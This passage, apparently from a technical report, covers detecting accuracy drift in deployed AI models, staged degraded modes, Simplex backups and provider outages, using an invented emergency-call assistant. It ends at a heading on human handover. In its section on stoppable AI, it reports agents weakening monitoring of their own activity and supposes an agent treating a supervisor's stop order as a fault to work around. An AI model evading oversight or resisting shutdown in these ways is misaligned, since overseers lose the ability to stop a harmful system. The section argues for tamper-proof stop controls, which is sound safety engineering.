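A supplier can also be the cause. In March 2023, developers who used OpenAI's GPT-4 reported that it was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), no monitoring alert fired. The paper estimates that teams take between 24 hours and several weeks to notice such changes, because monitors that count software errors don't detect them. The county's model runs on an outside company's computers, so this could happen there too.

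The first signs that conditions have left the tested range tend to appear within seconds, but they reveal little about the system's accuracy. Direct measurements of accuracy usually come last and can take days.

### Sensors and services

The first check is whether the system's components are working. Each component sends a regular "heartbeat" message, and software confirms that readings are recent and physically possible. Missing heartbeats can alert the centre within seconds that it has lost the link to the model's host, and old timestamps can show that a location feed has frozen.

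These checks miss values that are plausible but wrong. Sen and Dasgupta warn that an attacker's false readings can also mislead the software that looks for anomalies.

They also miss changes in how people use a working instrument. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. Each result could still be valid, but the model became less accurate for some patients. Its AUROC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases.

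### Changes in the inputs

Drift detection compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch from the tested range and estimates whether chance could explain the difference. Out-of-distribution detection checks a single input, usually by measuring how far it lies from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines out-of-distribution detection for medical images with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range.

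Both methods work without the correct answers, but they need enough cases. Subasri and colleagues found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but running their detector daily on the latest 14 days of patients revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long window can average out a short crisis, but a short window may contain too few patients to detect it. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

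Input tests are weakest when the meaning of an input changes, which *What Changed?* (2026) calls "real drift". In the flood, a test might detect that more callers are mentioning cellars, but not that those calls have become more urgent.

### The model's own uncertainty

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer. If the assistant's top probability averages 90% on ordinary calls but 70% tonight, tonight's calls are probably unfamiliar. The classifier already produces these probabilities with every answer, so checking them takes almost no extra computation.

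A check on the model's confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. For example, the assistant might place a flood caller's "I'm on the roof" in the middle group with 97% confidence. Detecting errors from a language model's internal signals is also hard. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested detectors for the point where a language model starts to make things up. One caught 34% of cases and another only 2%.

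### Disagreement between models

Models that agree on familiar inputs often give different answers on unfamiliar ones. A monitor can therefore run several models on the same inputs and measure how often they disagree, without needing to know the correct answers.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids the computation needed for several full models by training one model whose last layer has a range of possible settings. D3M draws many variants from that range and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on familiar batches shows which rates are normal. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch exceeds the normal upper limit.

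They compared D3M with seven other methods on shifts that had lowered accuracy, setting each to allow 10% false alarms. The table gives the share of shifts that five of the methods caught. The lymph node slides come from different hospitals, and the photographs are a newly collected version of a standard test set.

| Method | 10 slides | 50 slides | 10 photographs | 50 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
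| D3M (disagreement) | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| Ensemble of networks | 14% | 82% | 33% | 68% |
| BBSD (change in the model's outputs) | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (distance from the training data) | 16% | 89% | 5% | 4% |

In the invented flood, ten calls arrive in two and a half minutes and 50 calls in about 12 minutes, so the first two methods could save time. But D3M was erratic on a third dataset, of heart patients. With 50 patients, it caught 69% of shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

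Comparing models' answers doesn't reveal a mistake they all make, and the models tested on Colombian law usually made the same mistake. A second model trained on dry-weather calls would probably misjudge "water in the cellar" as the first did.

### Confirmed outcomes

Reports from crews and hospitals are the only direct evidence of accuracy, but they come late. Subasri and colleagues' model predicted deaths up to two weeks ahead, so confirming that a patient had survived took the full two weeks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this feedback is often delayed and incomplete, but operators need reliable estimates to decide whether to intervene.

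The gaps in the records are rarely random. If the assistant puts a trapped caller in the lowest-priority group and a neighbour rescues her, no crew may report on the call. The records will then contain most of the calls that the assistant flagged correctly but fewer of those it missed, so they will overstate its accuracy.

An experienced dispatcher could get answers faster by reviewing recent unflagged calls. In the invented flood example, she would expect 200 such calls to include about one miss in normal service and between four and five once unfamiliar calls are causing trouble. That difference is useful, but to find it she would have to review almost every call the assistant leaves unflagged in an hour.

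### CUSUM, a test for sudden change

Whichever signal the centre uses, it needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a test from the 1950s that adds up small pieces of evidence until they reach a threshold. After each observation x, it updates a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)])

Here p₀ is the probability of the observation in normal conditions, and p₁ is its probability after the change. The total rises when p₁ is larger than p₀ and falls when it is smaller. The total can't go below zero, so months of good results don't offset the evidence of a sudden failure.

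Suppose the invented centre uses CUSUM on life-threatening calls to detect a rise in the miss rate from the normal 5% to 20%. Each miss adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, and each correct flag adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. If the threshold is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, five misses in a row set off the alarm. False alarms will be at least 1,000 life-threatening calls apart on average, which is about two weeks at the normal rate of three an hour.

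The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount each observation adds after the change. That amount is 0.14 here, so detection takes about 49 life-threatening calls, or two hours in the flood. If crews' reports arrive six hours after the calls, the alarm sounds about eight hours after the change.

If a shift is abrupt, the observations are independent, and designers know the distributions before and after the shift, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) credits the full proof to Moustakides. Because the guarantee covers average delay, any single detection can take longer.

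It also lapses if the change differs from the one the designers assumed. If the flood raises the miss rate to only 10%, the total above tends to fall, and the alarm may never sound. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) addresses this by designing for the least favourable change in a family of possible changes. The centre could tune its test to a miss rate of 10%, the smallest rise it cares about. The test would then detect a rise to 20% after about 72 calls instead of 49. Detecting a rise to 10% would still take more than 330 calls, and only 240 arrive during the ten-hour flood.

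CUSUM can also track signals that arrive sooner than outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes applying it to the outputs of AI programs that read chest X-rays. The charts adjust for patients' age and sex and have separate limits for too many and too few positive findings. The adjustment may not capture every change in the mix of patients, so a real wave of pneumonia could be mistaken for a fault in the program.

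### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For the assistant, developers would take past calls for which they know the right urgency group and score how badly that group fitted the model's output. They would then find the cut-off that 90% of these scores fall within. For a new call, the set includes every group whose score is within the cut-off. An easy call might get one group and a hard call all three.

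The 90% holds if old and new calls are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A flood breaks that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the method after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target error rate α is 0.1 here, and αₜ is the working value used to build the current set. The term errₜ is 1 if that set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ was 0.005 in the experiments. Each error lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes for every error.

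Over T predictions, however the data change, the method guarantees that:

|average of errₜ − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

If the working value is 0.1 when the invented flood starts, the right-hand side is 181/T. This limits the error rate to 17.5% over the flood's 2,400 calls, but only to 85% over the first 240, which is hardly any protection. If the flood were so strange that every set was wrong, the sets would widen to include every group only after 23 errors in a row.

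In its original tests, the method predicted the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, and its coverage (the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer) stayed near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. A version with a fixed α failed to maintain that level. In a replay of the 2020 US presidential election with counties ordered by time zone, the method's coverage again stayed near 90%, while the fixed version's coverage dipped as the count moved from one zone to the next. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days or 300 counties, so a short failure would barely show.

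They also acknowledge that the method needs each correct answer before the next prediction. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if answers arrive τ predictions late and the working values all start equal, the bound is τ times as loose. With a delay of one hour, or 240 calls, the bound for the flood exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations of abrupt shifts, coverage generally fell further when the shift was larger or the delay was longer. They point out that a good long-run average can hide periods of low coverage, and that a method can reach its target by making its intervals uselessly wide. A set with all three urgency groups is always right, but it doesn't help a dispatcher. The centre should still track how often such sets appear, because a sudden rise suggests that the model can no longer separate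 the groups.

Other methods use conformal scores to raise alarms directly. *What Changed?* tested one called WATCH, which updates after every example. On a standard artificial data stream with sharp changes, WATCH raised the alarm within 34 to 51 examples, much faster than methods that wait for a block of data. The centre would receive that many flood calls in about 9 to 13 minutes, but the scores depend on the right answers, so the alarm would also have to wait until the calls' outcomes were known.

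### Harmless and harmful change

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that degrades performance excessively. Many shifts are not harmful by this definition. For example, if the county's phone company improves its sound quality, a sensitive input test may raise an alarm even though the assistant ranks calls just as well as before.

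*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) shows how often detectors make this mistake. It tested 16 detectors on 14 shifts in data, including medical, financial and image records. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning they lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The detectors monitored TabPFN and TabICL, two models that make predictions from tables of examples. Each detector received batches of 128 cases and had a false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data. The table averages the results for six detectors over the seven harmful shifts and over the other seven.

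| Detector | What it measures | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | Difference between batches | 89% | 9% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | Difference between batches | 94% | 17% |
| Top probability | The model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance from the training data | 65% | 61% |
| CALD on TabPFN | How easily the model can contradict itself | 77% | 47% |
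| CALD on TabICL | How easily the model can contradict itself | 95% | 57% |

The first two detectors caught most harmful shifts because they raised an alarm at almost any change. In one dataset, the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate, yet both detectors and the confidence check raised an alarm every time.

CALD, the paper's own method, briefly retrains part of the model to stay correct on a set of familiar cases with known answers while contradicting its earlier answers on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict and errors on the familiar cases stay high. If it differs, the model can achieve both aims, and the low error on the familiar cases triggers an alarm.

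CALD on TabICL had the best balance in the table between catching harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms. It caught no more harmful shifts than a simple check of the model's confidence, but its false alarm rate on harmless shifts was 12 points lower. The comparison slightly favours CALD because the researchers used known shifted data to choose one of its settings, although a fixed setting gave similar average results.

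Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. A shift is harmful if it brings more of the cases that the model gets wrong, but a monitor without the right answers also responds to other changes in the data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from merely unfamiliar data. They also exclude from CALD's scope any change in how inputs relate to outcomes, so CALD offers no assurance about "water in the cellar".

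### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose the invented centre's detector checks recent calls every five minutes and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. With 288 checks a day, staff would get about 2.9 false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If each one put the assistant into its reduced mode for five minutes, the assistant would spend about 88 hours a year there needlessly, far more than the three hours the county might allow.

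The centre could wait for three alarms in a row. If checks are independent, the chance that a given set of three successive checks all give false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million. Three false alarms in a row would then occur about once every nine and a half years.

Waiting for three alarms in a row delays detection. Checks run every five minutes, so even if every check catches it, the third alarm comes 10 to 15 minutes after the change. That would use up most of the 15-minute limit the county set for losing the host. If each check has only a 70% chance of catching the change, getting three alarms in a row takes about half an hour on average, compared with about five minutes for a single alarm. At 3.6 additional missed calls an hour, the extra 25 minutes would mean 1.5 more missed calls.

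Real checks are seldom independent. On a normal day only five calls arrive in five minutes, which is too few to test, so each check might cover the last hour. Successive checks then share 55 of their 60 minutes. Subasri and colleagues' daily checks overlapped too, each sharing 13 of its 14 days with the one before. One odd cluster of calls can therefore trigger a run of alarms. A noisy phone line or a football crowd can also affect calls for hours, and an unrepresentative reference batch distorts every check.

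If each false alarm had an 80% chance of being followed by another, while the overall rate stayed at 1%, runs of three or more would occur two or three times a week instead of once in nine and a half years. Multiplying the probabilities would give far too low a figure, so the centre should run the whole rule on months of recorded calls and count the false alarms.

### Alarms that staff ignore

If a system raises 1,000 false alarms and four real ones in a year, a supervisor who ignores every alarm is right more than 99% of the time, so she has little reason to treat the alarm on the night of the flood differently. Leach describes reviewing hundreds of security breaches at shops and other businesses where teams "responded to so much noise while the incident went undetected".

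Nguyen, Shui and colleagues note that smaller batches allow earlier alarms but give noisier estimates, so users have to choose a size that suits their tolerance for alert fatigue. A flood changes the number of calls, the background noise and callers' vocabulary at once. Some of these changes are harmless, so false alarms will tend to cluster during the flood, when dispatchers have the least time to investigate them.

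Information from outside the software, such as an official flood warning, can make an alarm more believable. Suppose a check catches 70% of harmful changes, and such a change is present in one of every 10,000 ordinary checks. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. During a flood warning, the chance that the assistant's accuracy has fallen might be 50%. In that case, 70% of alarms would be real even if harmless changes raised the false-alarm rate to 30%. The county could therefore require three alarms in a row on ordinary days but respond to a single one during a flood warning.

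It should also decide in advance who receives each kind of alarm. A technician can investigate a change in the inputs, while dispatchers need to hear only about evidence that the rankings have become worse. Detection research gives little help with this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several recent methods for separating harmful from harmless shifts and finds that none connects its alarms to a response procedure.

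## Reducing service in planned steps

An alarm is useful only if someone has already decided how the system should respond. Designers therefore plan a series of reduced modes, each relying less on the AI model than the one before. This keeps a small fault from shutting down the whole service, and staff don't have to improvise when a large one occurs.

### Five modes for the call centre

The table shows such a series for the invented emergency-call assistant, with invented thresholds. "Low confidence" means the model assigns its chosen urgency group a probability below 80%.

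| Mode | Trigger | What continues | Message to dispatchers | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | None | The model sorts every call into three urgency groups | None | None |
| Restricted scope | Low confidence on more than 20% of the last 100 calls | The model sorts the calls it is confident about, and dispatchers sort the rest | "Grey calls have no ranking. Sort them yourself." | Low confidence on fewer than 10% of the last 100 calls |
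| Advice only | A reviewer finds at least four missed life-threatening calls among 200 unflagged ones | Dispatchers sort every call, then see the model's suggestion | "The model is making mistakes. Decide first, then compare." | Two reviews in a row find no more than two misses each |
| Fixed rules | More than 20% of requests to the model's host fail for two minutes | Rules on the centre's own computers flag calls about breathing, bleeding or rising water indoors | "The model is off. Simple rules are setting the flags." | 99% of test requests succeed for 30 minutes, and a supervisor agrees |
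| Safe stop | The rules fail a self-test, or the centre's computers go down | Every call still reaches a dispatcher, in order of arrival | By radio: "No flags. Sort every call yourself." | The rules pass a test on recorded calls, and a supervisor agrees |

The system doesn't have to pass through every mode. If the link to the host fails, it goes straight to fixed rules, because the model can't give advice either. A lower mode also isn't always worse. When calls are unfamiliar, the model flags only 80% of the life-threatening ones, while the rules flagged 88% in the earlier example. If the rules did as well on unfamiliar calls, switching to them would prevent about two missed calls an hour. The county can test this by running both the model and the rules on the same recordings.

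In advice-only mode, the dispatcher decides first, then sees the model's suggestion as a second opinion. Dispatchers miss 25% of life-threatening calls unaided, and the model misses 20% when calls are unfamiliar. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same call only 5% of the time. The real figure would be higher because some calls are hard for anyone to judge. Comparing the two answers also takes time.

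Each message gives dispatchers instructions, because an error code is of little use to someone in the middle of a call. The last message goes out by radio in case the screens have failed.

### Different thresholds for leaving and returning

Suppose the centre used 20% as the threshold for both entering and leaving restricted scope. Readings taken every five minutes in the flood might be 14%, 21%, 18%, 22%, 19%, 23%, 17%, 12% and 9%. The system would change mode six times in 25 minutes, and dispatchers would have to keep checking which calls were theirs to sort. If the system still entered restricted scope at 20% but returned to full service only below 10%, it would change mode twice. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. Here it would keep the system in restricted scope for 35 minutes instead of 15.

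In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a motorised arm, with a simpler controller as backup. They calculated an instability index, which was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which they estimated the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when it fell to 0.1.

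A wide gap doesn't always matter. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled delivery robot and found that changing the size of the gap had no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path. They attribute this to the shape of the region from which their backup controllers could recover. To stop the robot switching back and forth between two backups, they let it switch only to a backup that recovers faster. The call centre has a similar one-way rule for its two lowest modes, which software can enter by itself but can't leave without a supervisor's approval.

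### The Simplex arrangement

Nobody can fully verify a large neural network. In a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way to safely use components that can't be fully verified. In his Simplex arrangement, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the system crosses a safety limit. According to Foo's slides on the paper, its main point is that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions.

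*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete items. A small verified program then quickly checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. So the final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

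The call centre can use part of this directly. A small program can check that every call that entered the queue is still there, and can place a call by fixed rules if the model hasn't ranked it within ten seconds. But the program can't check the ranking, because there is no quick test of how urgent a call is.

A machine's monitor often can't determine whether a steering command is correct either. In Sha's solution, the monitor accepts a command only if the simple controller could recover from the state the command would leave the machine in. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

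### The timing condition

The switch must happen while recovery is still possible. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, and let h be the time until the next check plus the time a switch takes to have an effect. The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge at time t only if:

predicted state at time t + h is in R

Suppose a robot is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second and must stay within 1 metre of its path. If the backup needs 0.3 seconds to take over and then 0.4 metres to stop the drift, the monitor has to switch to it before the robot is 0.3 metres off its path.

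Checking only the current state can't guarantee that a machine stays in R, because one bad command can carry it out before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of R was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

Jäger and colleagues measured how far ahead the monitor has to look. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they injected faults into its main controller. In an idealised simulation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The table gives the real robot's results, totalled across three arrangements of backup controllers on three circular tracks.

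| Look-ahead | Largest distance from path | Backup takeovers | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The idealised simulation left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so a proof based on it didn't hold in practice. Looking further ahead makes the backup take over earlier, but the interruptions can still be few and brief. On a city test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the backup briefly took over from a neural network that had learned from human driving an average of once per run, not counting some takeovers at the start and end of the route.

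Sha also requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues ran the two in separate virtual machines on one circuit board. Their monitor also checked that the network's answers arrived on time. The slowest of 10,000 answers took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit.

A verified backup can become unsafe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a machine behaves, so the original design no longer suits it. Fixed rules for emergency calls have the same weakness, because rules written in dry weather will misjudge "water in the cellar" just as the model does. A second copy of the model would share its faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different methods or sensors.

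*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. The model proposes actions, and a monitor determines whether they take effect. The monitor can block or alter one action without replacing the model. The backup can do much less than the main system. For example, it might hover, abort the task or travel slowly. The paper is a research agenda, so the evidence that Simplex works still comes mostly from machines that move in ways engineers can describe with equations.

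### Letting the model decline

In abstention, a model declines individual cases but continues to handle others, as in restricted scope. It usually answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, which here is its error rate.

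A higher threshold reduces coverage but can reduce errors. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Their system cut its error rate to 2% by answering only 60% of cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the system's five best guesses.

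Errors on declined calls also matter for the call centre. The next table shows one invented hour of the flood, assuming dispatchers put 20% of declined calls in the wrong urgency group.

| Model answers | Calls it sorts | Its errors | Its error rate | Calls left to dispatchers | Their errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 240 | 26.4 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| At 80% confidence or more | 180 | 8.4 | 4.7% | 60 | 12 | 20.4 |
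| At 95% confidence or more | 120 | 2.4 | 2% | 120 | 24 | 26.4 |

The strictest rule gives the model a very low error rate but leaves callers no better off than if it had answered everything. C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that if declining a case does as much harm as c errors, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. Here c is 0.2, so the best threshold is 80%. If each declined call takes two minutes to sort, sorting them occupies two of the centre's 12 dispatchers under the 80% rule and four under the 95% rule. Counting the dispatchers' time would raise c and lower the best threshold.

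This calculation assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which may not hold during a disruption. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that after a distribution shift, a model may decline too often or answer cases it should decline. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested several abstention rules for decision systems built on language models, across nine shifted settings. One conformal rule had a target error rate of 10%. With one underlying model, it answered 53.6% of inputs, and 24.5% of those answers were wrong. With another, it answered 73.8%, and 12.1% were wrong. Some excess over the target was likely, because the rule limits how often its prediction sets omit the right answer across all inputs, not how often the accepted answers are wrong.

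A threshold can also be unreliable when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* found that a threshold can trade coverage against errors smoothly and still fail to reflect that the model has lost evidence. So the centre shouldn't count on the model to decline calls when the location feed fails. An ordinary rule can send every call without a location to a dispatcher.

### Losing the model provider

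OpenAI's services had several documented faults in November 2026. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 affected components, including login, in the interface that other companies' software uses. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests* (2026) reported errors on a single model, which lasted 56 minutes according to IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026). IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded a ChatGPT fault that lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes.

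Switching to another OpenAI model would probably have worked for a customer on 19 November, but it was unlikely to have worked on 9 November, when the fault affected so many components at once. A second model from the same provider therefore offers little protection against an outage of the whole provider.

In all three cases, OpenAI reported raised error rates, not a complete stop. A trigger that fires only if the host stops responding might never fire during such a fault, so the centre's trigger counts failed requests. Both faults with known durations lasted far longer than the 15 minutes the county allows for switching to a reduced mode.

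Retrying failed requests can make an outage worse. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated failures of a main provider during 100 simultaneous conversations. When the software retried at fixed intervals, its requests kept exceeding the backup provider's rate limit and locked the software out. The remedy was to wait longer after each failure and randomly vary the waits, so that the requests didn't all arrive together.

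Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that routes requests between providers, also tested whether a backup model could use facts from earlier in a conversation. In 750 switches, it did so correctly 99.2% of the time if the software forwarded the whole conversation, and almost never if the software forwarded only the last message. The second result followed from the test's design, since a model can't use a fact it never received. It may also exaggerate the problem in practice, because the paper describes two popular routing products as resending the same request, which could include the history. The risk is still real for a call centre, where a backup that receives only "she's stopped now" would lack the context that the caller was describing a child's breathing.

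Other differences between models are harder to see. Suppose a backup model flags 90% of life-threatening calls, slightly better than the fixed rules, but wrongly flags 20% of the other calls instead of 5%. In the flood it would raise about 65 flags an hour, nearly twice the usual number and above the county's limit of 50. Its confidence scores may also mean something different, so it needs its own thresholds. Even the same model can change if its provider updates it without notice, so the system in *RLM-Cascade* (2026) always requests a fixed version. When the provider retires that version, the centre has to test the replacement.

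A smaller model on the centre's own computers would keep working without the link or the provider, but it would still need power and would probably be less accurate. Stored answers can't rank a new call, but they can help with recurring questions, such as which shelters are open, if the screen shows how old each answer is. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes a similar compromise for databases, in which read-only copies can answer queries while the main database is down and new entries can wait in a queue.

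### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers distinguish failover, which repeats a task on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. The article is based on an internal essay, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), which treats the number of modes as an important measure of a system's complexity.

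Gabrielson objects to fallbacks mainly because they run so rarely that faults in them can stay hidden for years. Engineers find it hard to recreate the conditions that would trigger a fallback, and by the time one fails, the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. A fallback also adds load or slows the system just when something else has gone wrong. He argues that improving the main system usually does more good than adding a fallback.

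His main example is an outage at Amazon around 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds, which each web server read from a cache, a local store of recent data. If a cache failed, the server fell back to querying the central database. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

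Emergency services could repeat this mistake if every county in a region used the same small backup provider. A failure of the main provider could then overwhelm the backup in minutes.

But the argument is weaker for services that people can't do without. Amazon often lets the calling software retry later, but a county can't ask someone trapped by floodwater to try again later. Gabrielson himself accepts that an airport needs whiteboards when its display boards fail, even though whiteboards are awkward to use. When a fallback is essential, he advises using it as often as possible. A service can run both the main method and the fallback all the time and choose between their answers at random, so that engineers notice when either stops working.

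The call centre can't copy that exactly. It takes about 26,000 life-threatening calls in an ordinary year, and the rules flag seven percentage points fewer of them than the model does. If the rules were used for even 1% of calls, the centre would miss about 18 more a year, while the reduced mode prevents only two or three misses. A better option is to run the rules silently on every call and compare their flags with the model's. That would show whether the rules still work, but not whether the switch works or whether dispatchers know what to do. Four half-hour drills a year would test both and would add about 0.4 missed calls. They would use two of the three hours that the county allows in reduced mode when nothing is wrong.

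Amazon's other alternatives also suit the centre. AWS sends security credentials to its servers hours before they need them, so a short delivery failure does no harm. The county could likewise store flood maps and lists of care homes locally before a storm. AWS also avoids changing several of its independent groups of data centres at once, because any change can cause a failure. For the same reason, the county shouldn't update the model and the rules on the same day.

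The objection to extra modes is a good reason to have few of them. Five modes allow 20 possible switches from one to another, while three allow six. If drills show that dispatchers confuse the restricted-scope and advice-only modes, the county should drop one of them.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe for many machines, and designers often treat it as the safe choice, but it can also cause harm. A delivery robot that stops on an empty pavement does little harm, but if Nesti and colleagues had switched off both controllers, the pendulum would have fallen. A drone can hover only while its battery lasts, and a driverless car that stops in a junction may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance.

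Designers must therefore consider what happens in the hours after a stop. At the call centre, "safe stop" applies only to the ranking software, and dispatchers still need a working phone system, a paper form and a rule for which caller to answer first. The safest action can also depend on timing. Stopping the assistant at 03:00 on a quiet night does little harm, but if it is stopped at the peak of the flood, the centre misses about five more life-threatening calls an hour than in normal service.

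### A service that persists and an AI that people can stop

Designing a service to be hard to stop becomes dangerous if it makes the AI hard to stop too, since people need to be able to interrupt a system that is doing harm. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. An agent told to keep the rankings going through any disruption might treat a supervisor's order to stop as another fault to work around.

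Ordinary software can have the same effect. Suppose a supervisor stops the model because it is ranking trapped callers too low. The failover program detects that the model has stopped responding and starts another copy on a second host, so the bad rankings return a minute later. Recovery software needs a way to distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure, such as a stop setting that it must check before starting anything and has no permission to change.

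Much of the conflict disappears if the county defines the essential service as getting help to the most urgent callers first. The model is only one way of doing that, so the service can continue without it. A good reduced mode also lets people justify stopping the model on weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose the supervisor knows that the model is either working normally and flagging 95% of life-threatening calls, or faulty and flagging only 60%. If the alternative is unaided dispatchers, who flag 75%, stopping the model reduces expected missed calls only if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 57%. With fixed rules that flag 88%, that threshold falls to 20%.

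If the model is easy to stop, an attacker could switch it off while it was working well, or a nervous official could do so after one odd ranking. Requiring two people to approve a stop would make unjustified stops rarer but would delay justified ones. Since the fixed rules limit the harm from a mistaken stop, the county should let any shift supervisor stop the model and require a second person's approval to restart it.

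The stop control also has to be out of the model's reach, following Sha's rule that complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller. The model should not have permission to change the monitor, the thresholds, the logs or the fixed rules, or to restart itself. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that the greater engineering challenge for banks is keeping AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks. At the call centre, if the stop control loses contact with the model, the model's rankings should stop taking effect and the fixed rules should take over. One more broken cable could then put the centre into a reduced mode, but a model that nobody can stop would no longer decide who gets help first.

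## Passing work to people when the system cannot cope

Most of the call centre's reduced modes leave dispatchers with more of the sorting. Such a handover, in which the AI system passes a decision or task to a person, works only if enough people are free and have the time, information and practice to do the job. In a crisis, all of these can run short at once, so a handover can be less cautious than it looks.

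### The San Francisco blackout

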